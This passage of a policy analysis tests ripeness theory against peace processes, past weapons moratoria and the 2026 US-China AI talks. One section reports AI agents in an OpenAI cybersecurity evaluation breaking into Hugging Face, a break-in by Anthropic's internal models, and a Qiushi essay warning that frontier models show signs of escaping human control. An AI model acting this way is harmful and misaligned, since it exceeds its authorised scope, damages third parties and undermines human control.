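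Schiff's later study, *On success and failure* (2014), usefully compares Aceh with a failure, the peace process of 2001 to 2004 in which the Sri Lankan government and the Tamil Tigers reached no agreement. Schiff finds that the theory helps to explain how both sets of talks came about, and may help to explain why only one succeeded. *Readiness Theory* (2021) compares Aceh with Sudan. But all three conflicts produced talks, so neither study can show whether readiness predicts the start of negotiations.

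### When each kind of evidence becomes available

Public statements are available immediately, and Zartman relies on them when he tells analysts to look for expressions of pain and impasse. Nathan considers them unreliable because threats to escalate and appeals for peace can both be bargaining moves. Pruitt notes that while Gerry Adams, the leader of Sinn Féin, was secretly communicating with Britain, his public language stayed fiery and the IRA's violence continued.

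A change in what leaders say is more informative, especially if it costs them support. Pruitt counts eight conciliatory statements and actions that the two sides in Northern Ireland made in turn, starting in 1988 and leading to the talks of 1997, including a three-day IRA ceasefire. He calls them "highly prognostic", but he identified them knowing where they had led, and he does not count similar gestures that came to nothing. The same caution applies to what American and Chinese leaders say about AI.

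Secret contacts are better evidence of willingness, since leaders who make them risk their positions and sometimes their lives. Nelson Mandela, then in prison, began meeting members of the South African government in 1986, and formal negotiations started in May 1990, so anyone who knew of the meetings had about four years' notice. But leaders hide such contacts carefully, and exposure can end them, as it ended a channel between British intelligence and Adams's deputy, Martin McGuinness, in 1993.

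People with access to a secret channel can still misread it. Intermediaries may exaggerate each side's flexibility. Israel asked Egyptian President Hosni Mubarak to check whether the PLO's representative at Oslo was accurately reflecting the views of PLO leader Yasser Arafat. A party also needs less readiness to explore a settlement than to negotiate one, so secret contact may not lead to negotiations. At Oslo, however, the secret channel became the negotiation, so a forecaster who discovered it in the summer of 1993 would have been too late to predict the start of talks.

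Mediators can interview the parties privately while a conflict continues, though the delegates from Darfur had as much reason to mislead the mediators as the public. People usually speak more freely after a settlement, but by then they know the outcome. Father Alec Reid, who carried messages between Adams and both the British and Irish governments, gave no interviews until well after the Good Friday Agreement.

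Memoirs can provide a leader's own account of a change of mind, which a test of the theory needs. In his memoir, which Pruitt quotes, Mandela gives two reasons for seeking talks in 1985. Military victory was "a distant if not impossible dream", and a great many people would die for nothing if the conflict continued. He also had some reason for optimism, because the minister of justice had made a courtesy visit to him in hospital after an operation. This account matches Zartman's definition almost exactly and dates the change, though it covers only one side. However, the book came out in 1994, after the negotiations had succeeded and Mandela had become president, so a letter from 1985 would be stronger evidence.

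Archives may contain such letters, along with minutes and intelligence assessments that officials wrote before they knew the outcome. Officials write to persuade their colleagues, however, so these documents may not show what they believed. Armed groups often keep few records, and governments tend to keep their most sensitive files closed for decades. Historians can use archival documents to test ripeness theory on old conflicts, but the documents become available far too late for a forecast.

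Intelligence gathering is the main way to get private evidence in time. Nathan recommends that United Nations mediation teams have a unit to monitor and analyze the parties' internal politics. Such a unit might have helped in Darfur, where the mediators lacked even basic information. It would not help outside forecasters, because they could not see the evidence or check the conclusions drawn from it.

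### Offers that change what they are meant to reveal

An offer of talks can change the beliefs an analyst is trying to measure. This follows from Görzig and Hofmann's argument that a stalemate and a way out can undermine each other. A faction that takes a generous offer as a sign of weakness becomes more hopeful about a deal but less convinced that it has to accept one now.

Gunter's formula multiplies a faction's optimism by its motivation. Suppose an offer raises optimism from 3 to 5 but lowers motivation from 7 to 4. The product falls from 21 to 20, and a faction that was ready to negotiate no longer is. An analyst who noticed only the rise in optimism would expect the faction to still be ready.

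The evidence for the argument is mixed. In 2008 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, made an offer that he expected the Palestinians to welcome, but their president, Mahmoud Abbas, neither accepted nor refused it. Görzig and Hofmann contrast this with the Road Map, an international peace plan of 2003 that offered the Palestinians much less. On their theory, the poorer offer should have made a shared sense of stalemate more likely. By their own account, however, the Palestinian factions reunited behind the uprising because they saw continued fighting as a viable way to win, so they did not believe they were in a stalemate. The cases therefore give more support to the claim that a generous offer can divide a party than to the claim that a poor one helps it recognize a deadlock.

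### Whether mediators can recognize ripeness

Zartman replies to doubts about perception by saying that "alert practitioners" seem to have little difficulty identifying a hurting stalemate. Chester Crocker called timing "a matter of feel and instinct" but also described definite signs. In December 1987, he thought conditions in Angola were unfavorable for talks. By the end of January, Cuba had sent massive reinforcements without changing the position at the besieged town of Cuito Cuanavale, and Crocker believed the negotiations were about to change for good. *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, a United States Institute of Peace handbook that Zartman wrote with de Soto, is meant to teach this skill in five steps, which include assessing whether a stalemate exists and interpreting how the parties see their position.

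Mediators do have advantages over other observers, because they meet the parties in private, often for years, and can float a proposal to see how each side reacts. But Zartman's claim is hard to disprove, since anyone who misjudges the moment can be dismissed as not "alert". Much of his evidence also comes from the recollections of mediators who succeeded. Experienced diplomats can disagree too, as Baker and Holbrooke did over Yugoslavia. Yawanarajah (2016), in *Ripe, Ready or Strategic?*, concludes that neither ripeness nor readiness theory enables peacemakers to recognize the best moment except in hindsight. That may underrate some mediators' instincts, but testing those instincts would require judgements recorded in advance.

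One such judgement came in April 2006, when the chief mediator for Darfur, Salim Ahmed Salim, told the UN Security Council that the conflict "seems at last to be ripe for resolution", as Nathan reports. Salim was a former secretary-general of the Organisation of African Unity and had a team of advisers. Only one of the three rebel groups at the talks signed the agreement that followed in May, and the war continued. Salim may have been trying to encourage the Council rather than giving his honest assessment. If so, forecasters need to treat a mediator's public statements as cautiously as those of the parties.

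## Whether past weapons moratoria sped or stalled treaty talks

Almost all the evidence for and against ripeness theory comes from wars, but the nearest precedents for an AI pause are weapons moratoria. A moratorium is a declared, usually temporary halt to an activity such as weapons testing, which governments may adopt with or without a treaty. Four moratoria since 1958 show how treaty talks can go after a halt, though arms races differ from wars in ways that affect what the theory predicts.

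### How an arms race differs from a war

In a war, people are dying while leaders decide whether to talk, whereas most of the harm in an arms race lies in the future. The immediate harms are spending, accidents and radioactive fallout from nuclear tests, and governments can put up with those for decades.

Fear of a future war is painful too, but it can lead governments to build weapons as well as to limit them. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history of the nuclear test ban talks, describe American policy as ambivalent from the start. The United States kept looking for ways to control nuclear weapons, partly because it was so vulnerable to them. It also kept building them, for fear that the Soviet Union would make a technical breakthrough first. Advocates of new weapons could argue that the country had to stay ahead, without having to show that the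 weapons were useful.

Deadlock also means something different when two states can destroy each other. Many strategists think this kind of deadlock keeps the peace, so it may frighten both governments without giving either a reason to escape it.

A halt in an arms race also differs from a ceasefire, which stops the killing and leaves a front line that both sides can see. A test moratorium leaves existing weapons in place, lets design work continue, and doesn't settle who is ahead. It may even make that harder to judge, since rivals learn about each other's weapons partly through tests. A side that thinks it is ahead may welcome a halt that preserves its lead, or may fear that the other side will catch up in secret.

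Finally, ripeness theory explains why talks open, but diplomats discuss arms control every year in permanent forums, so we learn little from the opening of talks. A more useful test is whether governments gave up something they valued and whether they signed anything.

Just before each of these moratoria, an analyst could have used ripeness theory to predict either slower talks, because a halt relieves the pressure to negotiate, or faster ones, because a halt shows that the other side can stop. The same is true of an AI pause. Anyone who applies the theory to the past moratoria today already knows how the talks went.

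### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, use declassified American documents to trace how the testing stopped. The Soviet Union had just finished its largest series of tests so far when it announced a unilateral halt on 31 March 1958. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Talks on a permanent ban would open on 31 October, and all three countries hurried through more tests before then.

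American officials made predictions about the negotiations that August. John McCone, the new head of the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the country's nuclear weapons, opposed a halt because the negotiations were "likely to go on indefinitely". Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, thought a halt was worth taking a chance on because the Geneva meeting had produced the first serious discussion of disarmament controls.

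Ripeness theory could have supported either McCone or Killian. McCone could have pointed out that the United States did not believe it was in a stalemate. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had reported in March that the country should be ahead in nearly all weight classes of nuclear weapon by the end of the year. A halt would also reduce the fallout that had made testing unpopular. Killian could have replied that the Soviet halt and the scientists' report were the best evidence yet that Moscow would bargain. There may even have been a stalemate. Eisenhower complained that the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future", which is close to Zartman's "It can't go on like this".

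The talks opened on time, and both sides made concessions. In March 1959 the United States and Britain stopped insisting that a test ban be part of a wider disarmament agreement, and in July the Soviet Union accepted ten Western technical proposals for detecting high-altitude tests, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviets eventually gave up their demand for a veto over inspections. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all tests except small underground ones, which a moratorium would cover. The leaders still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium.

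They had a chance to do so at a summit in Paris that May, but lost it after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on the first of the month. The three powers went nearly three years without a full-scale test, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the Geneva talks ended in early 1962 without a treaty.

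McCone was therefore right about how long the talks would take, but the documents don't support the idea that the halt made the two sides complacent. The Pentagon constantly pressed for a return to testing, and Khrushchev's military pressed him to break the moratorium, so the halt did not resemble the comfortable stalemate Zartman describes.

The main obstacle was verification, and part of the difficulty came from an error. American underground tests in the last weeks before the halt produced seismic data suggesting that small explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists in Geneva had thought. The United States announced this in January 1959, two months into the talks. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles predicted that the Soviets would see a "breach of faith", and they refused to reopen the technical questions. The new analysis had greatly overestimated how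 many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, but the work was so secret that no one found the error for several years.

Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position". Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite a general account of this problem by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. The openness that reassures one side that the other is complying can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit. Although more pain may persuade a government to compromise in a war, a government that felt more threatened in this dispute had more reason to keep inspectors out.

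The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. In October 1962 they came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and on 5 August 1963 they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. This sequence is the best historical support for the view that danger leads states to sign treaties and that moratoria delay them. Burr and Montford agree that the crisis increased both sides' interest in a treaty.

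But the crisis did not resolve the dispute over inspections. In the early 1960s the United States usually asked for about 20 a year. By early 1963 Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, while Khrushchev would allow two or three. The governments avoided the problem by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal and continued. Eisenhower had proposed a similar limited ban in April 1959, and Khrushchev was still rejecting the idea in the spring of 1963, months after the crisis. He changed his mind after secret messages between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June. The Soviet Union was also quarreling with China, which was working on a bomb, and the American negotiator Averell Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China.

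The halt in testing probably helped start serious talks. The U-2 affair and disputes over verification explain the talks' failure better than any loss of urgency does. Nobody can tell whether the 1963 treaty would have come sooner if testing had never stopped.

### The renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defense. Unlike Eisenhower, he did not make this conditional on what the Soviet Union did.

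Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons that July, and Nixon endorsed its aims. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to ban chemical weapons too, which the United States would not accept. In March 1971 the Soviets dropped this demand, and in August the superpowers submitted identical drafts. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972, less than two and a half years after Nixon's announcement.

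In November 1969 an analyst who relied on the hurting stalemate would have seen little chance of a treaty. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was in a painful deadlock over biological weapons, and the United States had just given up its main bargaining chip by renouncing them. Reagan later objected that a nuclear freeze would reduce Soviet incentives to negotiate, and that objection would have applied even more strongly here. The idea of a way out fits the treaty that followed better, since the renunciation was good evidence that Washington meant what it said. Even so, the Soviet position took sixteen months to change.

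There are other explanations. Nixon's advisers had concluded that biological weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, and Nixon himself stressed their "unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) also calls military value the most important influence on whether states want limits, but notes that states have sometimes restricted effective weapons. Relations between the superpowers were also improving. Their talks on limiting strategic nuclear arms had opened eight days before Nixon's announcement and led to agreements in May 1972.

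The convention was also quick to negotiate because it had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own program, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. In 1971, Moscow had publicly made an important concession, which counts as a sign of good faith under Walter's rules. A defender of ripeness theory could say that the Soviet negotiators were never serious, but nobody outside the Soviet government could have known that at the time. Someone who predicted in 1969 that the superpowers would sign a treaty and that both would stop making the weapons would have been right only about the signing.

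### The test moratoria of the early 1990s

For twenty years after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, disputes over a complete test ban spoiled most of its review conferences, according to *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021). Then several governments stopped testing. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, and a year later Mikhail Gorbachev declared a moratorium, which Russia continued. President Mitterrand suspended French tests in 1992, apparently to the surprise of his military. That autumn the US Congress imposed a nine-month halt.

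The American law also banned tests after 30 September 1996 unless another country tested, and allowed up to 15 more before then, mainly for safety. The Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* quotes two of the law's supporters. Senator George Mitchell wanted to help Yeltsin against Russian military men who might rebuild the nuclear arsenal. Senator Mark Hatfield asked whether the country was really "locked into the proposition that testing goes on in perpetuity". Hatfield sounded impatient with an endless program, but neither senator was describing a painful deadlock.

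It is hard to find a stalemate in 1992 that was hurting both sides. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and the United States could have continued nuclear testing at little risk. Ripeness theory would have given an analyst little reason to expect serious talks. A testing halt that suited everyone might have remained informal, because no government was suffering enough to turn it into a treaty.

President Clinton extended the US moratorium on nuclear testing in July 1993, and in August the Conference on Disarmament, the permanent negotiating forum in Geneva, agreed to negotiate a ban. Stephen Ledogar, the American negotiator, recalled in an interview published by ADST (2016), a US diplomatic oral history project, that most of the participants had been interested in a ban but the American administration had long preferred other subjects. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) covers the negotiations,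 which lasted from 1994 to 1996. Clinton and 65 other national leaders signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature.

This case also shows that a halt can speed up talks without causing pain, by setting a deadline. *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (Arms Control Today, 2019) explains that Clinton adopted the law's cutoff date as his goal for the treaty. In May 1995, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend it indefinitely and called for a test ban no later than 1996 (Congressional Research Service, 2003). The test ban treaty was signed six days before the American cutoff.

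A White House statement in Public Papers of the Presidents (1993) said that a global moratorium would contribute to completing a test ban by 1996. On the same day, Clinton ordered the Department of Energy to prepare to test again the following year, so the American halt came with a threat to end it. In 1996 the administration opposed an amendment that would have loosened the testing cutoff, warning of a "genuine risk of delaying or derailing" the negotiations in a letter reprinted in the Congressional Record. These statements are better evidence than later recollections because they date from before the signing, but they come from an administration that wanted the treaty and was trying to persuade others.

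The halt was one of several causes. Clinton was keener on a test ban than George H. W. Bush had been. The end of the Cold War had made new weapons less urgent, and countries without nuclear weapons could ask for a ban in return for extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States also had to find ways to keep its warheads safe and reliable without testing, which was one of the most important issues in its internal debate.

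Not every nuclear power stopped testing during the talks. China tested four days after the decision to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its fourth test since September 1992. In June 1995 the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced eight more tests in the South Pacific. Both countries kept negotiating while they tested, and signed the test ban treaty after finishing their last series. The talks therefore did not depend on a complete halt, and France and China may have found it easier to accept a permanent ban once they had the data they wanted.

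Of the four cases, this one best supports the view that a halt can speed up talks, and it is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that parties must be hurting before they negotiate. But the treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

### The pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, and the crew of the International Space Station had to shelter in their capsules. The test created more than 1,800 pieces of debris large enough to track, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025). The episode was a small version of the catastrophe that Zartman says can help ripen a conflict. In April 2022 the United States responded by promising not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles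 launched from the ground, sea or air.

The promise is narrow. Its wording does not prevent the United States from developing anti-satellite weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2022) or rule out using them in a war (Secure World Foundation). When it made the promise, the United States had not conducted a destructive test since 2008. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that countries can check that these weapons work without such tests, for example by intercepting missiles or running simulations.

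An analyst using ripeness theory in 2022 would have predicted no serious treaty talks. Debris threatened everyone's satellites, but none of the main rivals seemed to think it was trapped in a painful deadlock. Someone who expected the pledge to offer a way out could have predicted progress instead, because a country with advanced weapons had limited itself first and other governments could see whether it kept its word.

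In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the same commitment, and 37 other countries had done so by January 2025. Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* judged in the meantime that the pledge had shaken up the discussion. But of the three other countries that have destroyed satellites in tests, China and Russia voted against the resolution and India abstained. SpaceNews (2023) reported that advocates were still looking for more pledges six months after the vote.

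No treaty followed. A new UN working group spent its first session, in April 2025, arguing over procedure and moved on to substance in July (Raju, 2026, *Space security governance*). Talks in July 2026 were more constructive, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but governments still disagreed about which weapons to regulate and how to verify any limits.

The prediction of no serious talks was correct, but it was easy to make because, as Raju notes, the UN's discussions on an arms race in space have been deadlocked for decades.

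The pledge was also a poor test of whether a halt helps treaty talks, because the United States was not asking for a treaty. In 2022 the State Department said it wanted other countries to make similar commitments (quoted in Arms Control Association, *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*, 2022). In October 2025 the United States told a UN committee that it favored non-binding measures and called proposals for binding ones "unverifiable" (United States, 2025). Russia and China want a treaty against placing weapons in space, which would restrict American plans for missile interceptors in orbit. *Golden Dome* (Lowy Institute, October 2026) concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little that it values.

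Meanwhile, the competition has moved to weapons that the pledge does not cover. CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States acknowledged operating weapons in orbit, and Russia replied that there was still time to prevent an arms race there. Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026) reports that on 5 December the American commander in the Indo-Pacific said China had used a weapon from space for the first time and had tried to hide it. An AI pause that covered only one kind of training run could similarly move competition to other kinds.

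### Why four cases do not give a rate

| Halt | What stopped | Treaty | Time from halt to signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | All American, Soviet and British nuclear tests | Limited Test Ban Treaty, which allowed underground tests | 4 years 9 months, including 23 months after testing resumed |
| 1969 | The American biological weapons program | Biological Weapons Convention, without inspections | Under 2½ years |
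| 1990–92 | Russian, French and American nuclear tests (France resumed in 1995) | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, not in force | About 4 years from the American halt |
| 2022 | Destructive American missile tests against satellites | None | No treaty after more than 4½ years |

Three of the four halts came before a treaty, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often halts lead to treaties, because these are well-known cases and moratoria tend to become well known when a treaty follows. At least three others could be added to the table. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in August 1985 and resumed them in February 1987 because the United States would not join. In 1985 Congress barred American tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union refrained from them, and the next year Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban. India and Pakistan each declared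 a moratorium after their nuclear tests of 1998, and neither has signed the test ban treaty.

If these three are added, treaties followed three of seven halts, or two of seven if the 1963 treaty is excluded because testing had resumed before the governments signed it. The result depends on which halts a researcher includes and how soon after a halt a treaty must come to count. None of these figures shows what would have happened without the halts.

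*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) analyzes 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021, using a database at Uppsala University. Nearly 40 per cent have no oversight, not even a procedure for consultation. New agreements with independent verification peaked at 17 in the 1990s, and there were none in the 2000s. This suggests that the treaties of 1963 and 1972 were not unusual in lacking inspectors, and that a forecast of an AI treaty needs to specify whether an agreement without verification would count.

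Wan and colleagues think that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable. This overlaps with Zartman's theory, since trust resembles the way out and vulnerability resembles the pain. But the peak came in the 1990s, when Washington and Moscow had less to fear from each other than at almost any time since 1945. Trust therefore seems to explain the timing better than pain does, although the analysis came from a two-day research event and tested neither explanation.

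The dataset cannot show how often halts lead to treaties, because it too selects on the outcome by including only agreements that governments reached. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to list every declared halt, including those that rivals ignored, and record whether the governments involved were seeking a treaty. They would also need comparable periods in which the same governments continued to build or test.

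## The US-China AI talks of 2026 as a test of advance judgement

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Analysts published their expectations at several points, so readers can compare those judgements with what happened, in a field where people now want to use ripeness theory. The theory covers the opening of talks rather than a treaty limiting AI development, which the two governments had not agreed on by early December.

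### What the two governments agreed

The leaders touched only lightly on AI at the Beijing summit of 14 and 15 May, and neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank. But the two countries did agree to a new round of official talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Officials from the Biden administration had held an earlier round with their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in 2024. By 11 July the governments had announced few details of the new round.

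The first exchange took place on 20 September in New York, as part of trade talks between the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on the AI discussion. Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

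Xi arrived in Washington three days later. After the summit the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents the channel would be used for or what each side would tell the other. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs.

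The two governments used different names for the dialogue. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and prefers "super intelligence". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term. The Chinese State Council called the new body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). An analyst would be taking a risk by relying on one side's account of something harder to check than a name.

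The AI talks in Shenzhen on 19 November were partly about military use. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military actions and that AI should not carry them out autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Both accounts are American, and neither mentions a signed text.

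A fourth meeting is due at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026).

### What forecasters expected

Expectations before Beijing were low. In March, the Union of Concerned Scientists' blog post *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* judged that cooperation with China was "anathema" to many people in the American AI industry and government, but that Chinese leaders were more open to sharing what they had learned. The post described attitudes more than it forecast events, but anyone who read it as a forecast would have been surprised in May, when the same American government agreed to talks. McGuire's prediction that no effective safety agreement was attainable while Beijing thought it could catch up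 has held so far.

After the Beijing summit, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) predicted that future engagement would manage tensions and limit risks without resolving the core conflicts. This describes the September and November results well, but it would also be a safe prediction for almost any two rivals that still talk to each other.

Two assessments published a day apart in mid-July disagreed about the prospects for the talks. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argued that governments cannot count and cap AI as they do weapons, because it is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over the chips, factories and talent behind it. It added that China knows it is behind in several critical areas, so it benefits from slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China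 Can Step Back from the Battle*, called the coming dialogue an "off-ramp" that both sides should be eager to take. In Zartman's terms, the institute denied that there was a stalemate, while MacCarthy claimed that there was a way out. Neither gave a date or a probability, so the modest results of September and November don't refute either assessment.

Three more judgements appeared before the Washington summit. The most hopeful was the Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article that urged Trump to secure a strong international agreement and said "the stage is set". No such agreement followed. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (14 September 2026) adds in its full headline that readers shouldn't count the two leaders out either. The first half of the headline was right, and no summit result could have disproved the second.

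The most specific advance judgement was the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which advised against expecting a treaty from the September dialogue and proposed five smaller results. The governments adopted one of them, an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, more or less as the paper described it. They also set a date for further talks, but on "risks and benefits" rather than the paper's proposed topic, slowing the pace of AI development. The other three proposals do not appear in the governments' published statements: a definition of a "genuine security threat", a promise to publish research on controlling AI, and a shared warning about losing control of it. Because the paper was making recommendations, the four that were not adopted as written should not be counted as failed predictions, but they do show how far the outcome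 fell short of what supporters of the talks thought achievable.

Bessent made the best-informed forecast, because as the chief American negotiator he knew what the two sides had already discussed and outside forecasters did not. On 10 November, in remarks reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the Shenzhen meeting to produce an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Something like the second part happened. After the summit he spoke about military decisions and unspecified safeguards, but he did not report any exchange of testing methods.

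The cautious forecasters did better than the hopeful ones, but, as with Ukraine, a simple rule did just as well. Predicting "no treaty at the next summit" was right all three times. Smaller steps were harder to predict, and the success of the red phone proposal might be stronger evidence of foresight if the United States had not already been moving in that direction. Before the talks, Reuters had reported that the United States wanted the two countries to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, and that it had suggested their laboratories share information to prevent them.

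### Signs that the conflict was ripening

The event that most resembles one of Zartman's catastrophes came in July. AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Anthropic disclosed a break-in by its own internal models the same month. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that OpenAI had called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot".

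The incidents did affect the debate. The Center for American Progress thought the shock had helped leaders on both sides see a reason to engage. It quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who called the attack by far the most visceral evidence yet of what losing control could look like. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security. The notification system that Bessent proposed that week seems designed for such incidents.

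But the two governments had agreed to hold talks in May, two months before the attack, so the attack cannot explain why they decided to talk. Anthropic's Mythos model, which came out in April, is a better candidate. Chow reports that its cyberattack abilities raised high-level concern in both countries. Even so, what former American officials told a San Francisco audience in July sounds little like pain. Jeannette Chu, who had handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, wanted dialogue because it would let Washington see China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and how to exploit them.

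The July attack also had no obvious common lesson, and a Chinese official could reasonably conclude from it that the world needed more Chinese AI. American agents had attacked an American company, and the Center for American Progress suspects that the Chinese Communist Party sees the main danger in a US laboratory rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his team had defended itself with an open model from China because the safeguards on closed American models had stopped it from using them. Roytburg (2026) reports his remarks in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* and notes that Delangue agrees with Xi that open models make companies safer.

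China's leaders did express fear of losing control of AI. In July, at the launch of a new international organization for AI cooperation, Xi said that countries must "ensure that AI is always under human control", and he repeated the point beside Trump in September. In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, went further. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

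The essay is good evidence that the Party now allows this fear to be expressed in its most authoritative publications. It is weaker evidence about why talks began, because it appeared six months after the agreement to hold them, and editors may have published it to prepare readers for a policy already under way. A forecaster in May or September could not have used it.

### Signs that it was not

American officials said repeatedly that they meant to stay ahead. "We can't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause." On the morning of the Washington summit, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China felt the same. In Shenzhen he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. The day after that summit, Bessent called American laboratories' technological lead the best defense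 against "dangerous" Chinese models.

What Washington did is more telling, since it had a cost. Loosening American controls on advanced chips was one of Xi's main requests in September. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened them instead, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in overseas data centers. The law firm Morrison Foerster gives 19 November, the day the leaders met, as the date the new rule took effect. A government that believed escalation was futile would have had little reason to do this in the week of a summit. (It could also have been trying to increase the pressure on China before bargaining, as Goldstein and Salib recommend, but Bessent did not offer to relax the rule in return for anything.)

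Similar evidence suggests that Beijing had not given up on catching up. Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders" for the best Nvidia chips that China can buy under license, which he attributed to China building its own. He thought the Chinese were probably many years behind in making chips, but ripeness theory depends on how they see their own position. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described Washington's selective approval of chip sales as a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and keeping China behind, and found no broader softening. It also highlighted an article that Anthropic had published on 14 May, the day the Beijing summit opened, urging the United States to slow China's AI development. Chinese readers thus saw an American company talk about safety and call for holding China back at the same time.

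The mistrust was mutual. Shortly before the Beijing summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, as Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports. Few of these statements suggest that either government saw a way out.

### The brief halts of June and July

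In June the US government took some of the most capable American models off the market. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an article by the security researcher Muhammad Amir published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, says that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models and that the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. The Center for American Progress similarly says that the government applied export controls to two models, Mythos and Fable, which were unavailable for weeks. It adds that the government later got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

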